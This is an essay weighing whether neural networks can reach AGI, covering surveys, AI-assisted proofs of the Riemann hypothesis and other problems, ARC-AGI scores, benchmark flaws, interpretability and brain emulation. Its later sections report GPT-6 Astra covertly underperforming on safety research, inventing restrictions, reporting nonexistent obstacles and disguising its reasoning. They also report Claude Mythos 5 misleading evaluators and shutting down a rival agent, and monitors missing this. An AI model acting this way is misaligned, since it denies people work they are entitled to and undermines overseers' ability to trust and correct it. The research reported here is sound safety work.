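In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for the report. Two-thirds were academics, 19% worked in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

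The survey doesn't show that 76% of AI researchers hold this view, though people often quote it that way, because respondents chose to take part and could skip topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots, so the 76% may come from a much smaller group than 475. The survey's phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. Reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers were only months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether more of that training counted as scaling.

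The Decoder lists the report's more specific complaints: poor long-term planning, no continual learning, no memory of particular events, weak causal reasoning, and trouble dealing with the physical world. In November 2025 an online essay, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, named similar problems, including data efficiency and reliability. It said language models had made no progress on any of the problems it named.

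Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, blamed the design of neural networks themselves. Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist at a French engineering school, submitted the paper in August 2023, when GPT-4 was new. His main objections were these:

- Game players, image generators and chatbots were separate systems, so none of them was general.
- Networks need enormous amounts of data. By his estimate, AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the game of Go, played for the equivalent of 44,750 years.
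- A network's input and output layers are fixed, so it can't connect to anything it wasn't built for.
- Anyone who changes the design has to train the network again from scratch.
- Training needs a measure of error that has a derivative. This excludes many tasks and leaves no place for hard rules.
- Chatbots only seem to have common sense, because they have learned so much by brute force.
- Repeated rounds of self-training bring smaller and smaller gains.

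The objection about generality was the first to become outdated. A single model can now discuss a photograph, write a program, play an unfamiliar game and steer a simulated robot, although it does some of these much better than others.

Sublime was right that the output layer is fixed, but that limits a network less than he thought, because a language model can combine its fixed outputs into text, including commands that operate almost any program. He also called it "absolutely impossible" for a network to connect to systems it was not supposed to reach, but in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests.

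The objection about derivatives was wrong even in 2023. Suppose a network gives each possible answer a the probability p(a), and a checker gives that answer a score R(a), such as 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. Training should raise the average score. If ∇ means the rate of change as the weights change, then

∇ Σ p(a)R(a) = Σ p(a)R(a) ∇ ln p(a)

Only p, the probability the network gives an answer, needs a derivative, so the score can come from any program, including one that applies hard rules. Suppose there are two possible answers, the right one scores 1 and the wrong one 0, and a single number z sets the probability of the right one through the S-shaped curve. If that probability is 0.2, the average score rises with z at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and one training step of size 1 raises the probability to about 0.23. AlphaGo Zero, one of Sublime's examples, learned from wins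 and losses, which have no derivative either.

His argument about shrinking gains assumes that gains approach zero for any fixed design. Even if they do, improvement could stop far above human level, as it did in Go. Developers also change the design. A new model needs training from scratch, but developers can use the old one to write and grade its training material, so much of what the old model learned carries over.

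### Three proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If this is true, the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they can be. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

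The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
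4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me". He also admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says that no human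 fully understands the proof yet.

This was joint work, and an exceptional mathematician chose the approach. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, found earlier the same month, is better evidence of what a system can do with less help. A research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found it on the third day of a run. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are each on or off and whose values stay between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies noticeably, some single input must have a noticeable effect on it. It follows that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who proposed the conjecture, wrote on his blog that Lean had certified the proof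 and that human experts had read and understood it.

On December 4 OpenAI added a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space that can be continuously deformed into a four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. In six papers, an internal OpenAI model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this fails. GeekRadar reported that the main result has a proof in Lean.

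These are three of many. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing problems that people had solved with AI since September. A list of successes can mislead, because AI might be solving famous problems that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, answers that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. They had also expected a proof to take longer. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had predicted 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

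### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Mathematicians spend years learning the background to a problem, and in a sense networks do too. The ARC-AGI tests instead measure the ability to work out a new rule from very little information. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses the puzzle games described earlier.

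| Test | Model | Date | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

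The early figures come from the papers that introduced the two tests. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, verified Astra's perfect score. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, people could solve all of its games.

The setup is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The perfect score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. If AGI means a machine that can do the work, this software can count as part of the machine, as long as nobody has written the answers into it. But the two runs used the same weights and scored 30 points apart, so how well the model performs on unfamiliar tasks depends heavily on the setup. That makes its performance on a new job hard to predict.

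### The case against benchmarks

In October 2026, a few weeks before the Riemann proof, Landgrebe and Smith argued that rising test scores are poor evidence of general intelligence because the tests are bad. They gave three main reasons, none of which relies on their argument about complex systems.

The first is contamination, meaning the test's answers were in the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in public software, the best models scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all cases.

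Tests can also be faulty. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected solutions that worked. These flaws make the scores less trustworthy, and Landgrebe and Smith count them against the scores, but rejecting correct solutions understates a model's ability.

Finally, developers tune their models to the measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. If a company tests 30 equally good versions and luck typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

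Landgrebe and Smith also point to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it at first, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. They concede that the new problems were longer and harder, so contamination explains only some of the gap.

Some of the evidence these critics cite has similar faults. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple paper, found that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, so a full answer for 15 disks lists 32,767 moves. Critics of the paper pointed out that some answers were too long for the models to write, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

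#### Why the proofs are different

A neural network could not have memorized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before one existed. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a human mathematician, did have a draft proof by November and had shown it to colleagues. But Mowshowitz describes its approach as distinct from Alpöge's, and by Masullo's own account its 940 pages were far from ready. The training data certainly contained useful ideas, including Stepanov's, as a human mathematician's education does. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in the Hindustan Times, found that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but had not put together. He thought at first glance that the full proof was quite different.

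The other two complaints don't apply well either. A proof checker doesn't reward long or confident answers, and a developer who tunes a model to pass it gets valid proofs, which mathematicians want. The main danger is proving the wrong statement by mistake, which is why the third of the four checks matters.

The complaints apply better to ARC-AGI. A developer can't train on the hidden puzzles but can train on thousands of similar ones, so a high score may show that a model quickly learns rules of that type, rather than rules in general. The complaints apply best where people or other models judge the answers. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that AI judges give higher ratings to answers that are longer or that include citations and formatting.

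That leaves it uncertain how well neural networks can do a large part of intellectual work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding. Landgrebe and Smith are right that a claim of general ability needs better evidence than a score, and there is less of that evidence outside mathematics and software.

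### Where the named deficits stand

#### Learning from few examples

Results on ARC-AGI-2 show that trained networks can now learn some kinds of rules from three or four examples. Training them still takes far more data than a person gets. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Chinchilla, an older model, trained on roughly 10,000 times as many. Sublime's complaint about data therefore still applies to training networks, but much less to using them.

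This matters most in subjects with little data. Where a program can check answers, a network can make its own data by trying again and again, as AlphaGo Zero did. Data can't be made this way for decisions in a rare kind of diplomatic crisis, for example.

#### Learning after deployment

A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. It can use the current conversation, and many products let it save notes to read later. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's name, but less well for skills, which are hard to write down. To change the weights, developers train the model further or replace it. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

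One reason not to let the weights change all the time is that new learning can destroy old learning. For example, a unit whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 0.5, correctly gives 1 when both inputs are on. Suppose it is then trained only on a new case, in which the first input is on alone and the answer should be 0. Training reduces w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, because the second input is off. The unit now gets the new case right but gives 0.5 for the old one. Weights of 0 and 1 would have handled both cases, but training on the new case alone could not raise w₂ to 1. Mixing in old examples fixes this, but requires storing them and training on them again.

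The lack of continual learning is probably the clearest remaining deficit. A new employee gets better at a job over months of doing it. Frequent new models and good notes may be an adequate substitute for this kind of learning in many jobs, but a model that learned from each user's work would be closer to what the critics meant.

#### Reliability on long tasks

Small error rates add up over long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. But if the model, or some program it uses, catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the success rate rises to 90%. This helps explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the work. At one mistake per million lines, the Riemann proof would have contained about 17 mistakes, and Lean would have rejected it.

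By late 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and sometimes much larger ones. In July Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, reported that Claude had translated its 535,000 lines of code into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Bun's large collection of automatic tests provided some of the checking that Lean provides for a proof.

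Landgrebe and Smith think AI-written code causes too many failures, citing Amazon's outages in March 2026 as an example. In a footnote, though, they call language models very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. That review is harder if the model doesn't report its problems. OpenAI found in November that, in two of its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed more often than its predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions made this much less common. So the critics' worry about reliability has narrowed to work that nobody checks, or that takes nearly as long to check as to do. That is still a serious limitation for a system that is supposed to replace most intellectual workers.

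### Networks or hybrids

Critics such as Gary Marcus had said for decades that neural networks would also need explicit symbols. Most of the researchers in the AAAI survey agreed, with 61.8% saying that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that progress means "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger".

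The strongest systems of 2026 combine neural networks with symbolic methods. A network proposes steps, tries alternatives, runs ordinary programs and sends its proofs to Lean, a purely symbolic system. Marcus claimed in July 2025 that such models had accidentally vindicated the case for combining the two, because they did better on hard tests when they could run code.

He has a point about the finished product. Without Lean, nobody would have believed 17 million lines of argument from a machine, and checkers like it also provide a training signal that next-word prediction can't. People wrote Lean by hand, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that for several years only two people were adding code to it. Mathlib, too, began as knowledge that people typed in line by line, much as the builders of symbolic AI had wanted.

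But Lean was available for years without producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The ideas for that proof came from a person and a network, just as the ideas for a difficult proof that Lean's users checked at Peter Scholze's request in 2021 came from Scholze, a mathematician. Critics of networks had mostly wanted symbols to do the reasoning itself, because they thought networks couldn't. Lean only checks the network's reasoning, as it does for human mathematicians, and nobody calls them hybrids for using it.

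The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, allows a rough comparison of systems with and without symbolic parts. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems, which worked in formal languages including Lean, scored 28 points out of 42 and took up to three days on some problems. In 2025, a Google language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary English, with no proof checker, scored 35 within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. An OpenAI model got the same score without any tools. The problems were different each year, and the newer models were better in other ways too. Still, if at least half of human-level reasoning had to be symbolic, removing the symbolic part should have lowered the scores sharply.

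The networks may have learned to manipulate symbols internally, but nobody built those symbols in, although advocates of hybrids had advised doing so. The survey's 50% figure is also hard to test, because nobody has said how to measure what share of a system is symbolic when a network writes the program, decides when to run it and interprets the result.

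## Whether the route is a bad one even if it works

Some critics accept that neural networks or brain emulation could produce an AGI, but doubt that anyone would understand it well enough to trust it. People can rely on a proof that Lean has checked without understanding the network that found it. Nothing like Lean exists for business decisions, medical advice or most other intellectual work, so anyone who gives such work to an AGI has to trust the AGI.

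### Building what nobody understands

Yudkowsky made this objection in his December 2008 essay "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". He described talking to a man who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person, so it can't be what makes a network work. He added that someone who built an AI this way would have no reason to expect it to do anything good.

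A commenter in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, replied that machine learning routinely produces programs that nobody understands but that outperform other methods. This answers Yudkowsky's belief that builders need a theory of intelligence first, but not his point that people who don't understand a mind can't expect it to behave well.

### Studying a network from inside

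A better reply to that point is that people can learn how a trained network works after they have built it. Researchers can record every unit, change any weight and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a living brain. One common method goes like this:

1. Record the activity of one layer while the model reads a great deal of text.
2. Train a second, simpler network to rewrite each recording as a sum, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each f is its strength. Training keeps nearly all the f's at zero for any one recording.
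3. Look at the texts that switch a feature on, and guess what it represents.
4. Turn the feature up or down, and see whether the model's answers change as the guess predicts.

In 2024 Anthropic researchers found millions of features in one of their models this way. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. But the features accounted for only about two-thirds of the variation in activity in the layer they studied.

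In 2025 another group at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This is good evidence that access helps people find hidden goals, although part of the benefit came from searching the training data, and the researchers had planted the goal. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, the physicist Ganguli (2026) still writes of AI's capabilities and weaknesses that "we barely have any scientific understanding of either".

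### A model that held back on safety research

In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on some safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher was stuck for days, then made quick progress after switching to another model.

*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, describes tests whose findings OpenAI published on November 4. OpenAI's team wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

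Astra's written reasoning showed only part of the cause. The gap was still 4.7 percentage points after the team removed every attempt in which Astra refused openly or wrote that it would secretly hold back. It fell to 0.75 points only when they also removed attempts in which Astra had expressed even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests that the doubts mattered, although Astra may have expressed them mainly on tasks it found hard for other reasons. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. Marcus Williams, a researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thinks the simplest explanation is that the model finds these tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse. OpenAI found no sign of a plan to obstruct safety research, but couldn't rule out motives Astra never wrote down.

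The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the programs that graded Astra's work in training tended to prefer quietly holding back to either refusing or doing the whole task. The team also suspected a dataset from another stage of training, which had made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. They tried removing its influence:

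new weights = final weights − (weights after the dataset − weights before it)

The gap disappeared, but the team couldn't conclude that the dataset had caused it, because other experiments did not show that the dataset alone could produce the gap.

Nobody could do this experiment on a person, so it supports the view that people can study networks from the inside. But OpenAI found the problem because staff noticed bad work. Its automatic monitors had mostly missed it, and ten weeks of investigation did not establish the cause. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, commented that "you have no idea what's going on in there". He exaggerated, since the team had several good leads, but the team understood too little to say whether the next model would have the same problem.

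Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra is more likely to deliberately conceal or disguise its reasoning, though it can't yet do so consistently on harder problems. Jakub Pachocki told reporters at the launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

### Safe because it is limited

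Anthropic publishes its own estimates of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. In August 2026 it raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In tests designed to bring out bad behavior, Claude Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work. It had also shut down a competing AI agent.

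METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. Its best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples the public version left out, it also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

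Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about how well people can predict a network's behavior without understanding how it works. Developers learn a lot by testing a model, much as doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But METR's reasoning makes the objection more serious for future models, because a model that is safe only because its abilities are limited may become unsafe as it improves. The evidence of 2026 is therefore strongest against making networks more capable faster than people learn to inspect them. It is weaker evidence for switching methods, because Yudkowsky's alternative was to understand intelligence first, and nobody has built a comparably capable system that way.

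### Trusting a copied person

A brain emulation might be just as mysterious as a neural network, since its makers could record every simulated neuron and still not know how it thinks. Its supporters would still trust it because it would be a person. People have long experience of judging one another, and a faithful copy of a kind person should be kind. Copies of trusted researchers could work on making other AI safe. Emulated workers could also do jobs that companies want AGI for, which would make it easier to ban more dangerous kinds of AGI. The most ambitious hope is that carefully enhancing an emulation could produce a superhuman mind that still has human values.

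A LessWrong memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, calls this safety case weak. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep can all change how people learn and feel, so small errors in an emulation's rules for learning might do the same. The result could be someone who is, in the memo's words, "effectively drunk or insane". Making the copy more intelligent would be a much bigger change than any drug causes. Even a perfect copy would be in a situation no human has faced, and the scan would have killed the original.

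The best answer to the worry about errors is that people know how a drunk or disturbed person behaves. The original's friends could question the copy for weeks before anyone gave it responsibility, and they have no such standard for a language model. They would be less likely to notice a slow change in the copy after it became very powerful, but such changes also happen to people with ordinary brains.

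### How a half-finished copy could lead to something else

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, raised a different problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People who set out to copy a brain may first learn enough to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Bostrom thought this kind of AI might be especially unsafe. *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* gives the reason to expect it first, which is that a better understanding of the brain would probably help people build it. The path might look like this:

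1. An emulation team can't measure how every synapse learns, so it looks for general rules that predict how synapses change.
2. The team tries the rules on a simulated patch of cortex, which learns a new task from a few examples without forgetting old ones.
3. The team publishes the rules, or a member takes them to another employer.
4. An AI company puts the rules into an artificial network, leaves out the biological detail it doesn't need, and makes the network much larger.
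5. The company trains the network to do useful work. It leaves out the parts of the brain behind fear or sympathy, because they don't help with the work and nobody knows how to copy them.
6. The network learns as efficiently as a person but lacks a person's motives. The emulation is still years from completion.

Researchers have taken the first step only in simple cases, such as the dopamine rule for a fly's memory cells. But the worry is plausible because learning on the job and learning from little data are two of the main things current networks do badly, so the brain's methods for doing them are the ones an AI company would most want.

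Bostrom also pointed out that even if emulation came first, it might not remove the risk from other AI. Someone would probably build other AI later, and humanity would then face two dangerous transitions. Supporters can answer that emulated researchers would help with the second.

#### The argument that the research is harmful

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that emulation research does more harm than good by default. The critic agrees that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be bad because AI companies would use the results. A copy needs far more parts of the brain to be a decent person than to be useful.

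The critic doesn't think a team could avoid this by working in secret, because the project would take too many people too many years. The critic also doesn't think the team could copy a brain without understanding any of it, since that would require an impossibly detailed scan. If the team used machine learning to fill gaps in the scan, the copy might act like a person for 30 seconds and then drift away from human behavior, because its trained parts wouldn't learn the way parts of a human brain do.

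Suppose a project has a 5% chance of finishing, a 45% chance of stalling with knowledge that AI companies can use, and a 50% chance of producing nothing important. It's worth doing only if the good from a finished emulation would be more than nine times the harm from the partial knowledge. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the critic is probably right that stalling partway is much more likely than finishing.

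Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees about projects to emulate a complete human brain, but he defends connectomics. He thinks the cortex learns in roughly the same way throughout, so small studies can already reveal most of what a full map of it would show. Human drives, by contrast, depend on thousands of small groups of neurons that each do something different, and researchers carefully describe only about ten of these groups a year. A map of all of them could help explain where kindness comes from, which might help people build kind AI. The critic answers that a published map would still make partial copies easier to build. Byrnes has the better argument, because the critic's case is mainly about learning, and a map shows a brain at only one moment.

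Another reply is that AI companies have taken very little from neuroscience lately. The LessWrong memo estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. That would bring AI forward by 0.03 × 0.07 × 365, or about 0.8 days, for each year until AGI. But the critic already accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, and blames this on how little anyone has managed to emulate. So the estimate is a fair guide to how much the next grant would speed up AI, but not to how much a project close to success would.

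### Whether emulation could arrive in time

Emulation can't make the arrival of AGI safer if AGI comes first. The memo's forecast is AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. Even that emulation probably couldn't form lasting memories.

AGI could speed up the work, but it couldn't make cells grow or chemicals soak into tissue much faster. The memo gives these times for the steps that would remain:

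| Step | Months | What limits the speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work out how neurons respond and learn | 3–12 | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 | Correcting a mistake takes weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks |

These add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo gives about six months as the most optimistic total and more than a year as more realistic, although its summary says "several years". The faster times assume about $10 billion of equipment, computer simulations that replace most of the experiments on neurons, and no major surprises.

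Running the emulation would then cost about $40,000 an hour, and it would think at most five times as fast as a person. The equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost about $8,000 even at top speed, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Living people can also be trustworthy, and they can use AI tools, so even if supporters could argue that the point is trustworthiness rather than low cost, an emulation's only clear advantages would be its speed and the ability to copy it.

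The memo concludes that funding emulation now would reduce the risk from AI only if countries agreed to stop AI development for long enough. If such an agreement has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and an emulation takes T months to build, then finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance of finishing before the collapse by about

hΔe^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T. The memo sets T at 12 months and estimates that spending $100 million now would save 0.3 months, which gives at most 0.9%. It lowers this to 0.3% because the agreement is unlikely to last the ideal time. It then multiplies by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful, a 10% chance that politics would allow such an agreement, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of an existential catastrophe if emulations arrived in time. By this estimate, the $100 million lowers that risk by about three in a million.

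Most of these numbers are guesses, as the memo admits. If both 10% chances were 50%, the benefit would be 25 times as large. Bensinger reports that OpenAI paused some model development in August, partly to make sure it could monitor its models, so a pause is conceivable. But one company pausing some of its work is very different from every country stopping for a year or more. The 0.3 months may also be too low, because it assumes that AGI would quickly redo most of today's research. An early discovery about how neurons learn might save more time.

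If AGI comes first, Bostrom's worry also becomes less pressing, since AI companies would have less to gain from the brain's methods. But a team could discover those methods decades before anyone finishes a human emulation. Research toward emulation could therefore make AGI more dangerous even if emulation itself comes too late to make AGI safer.
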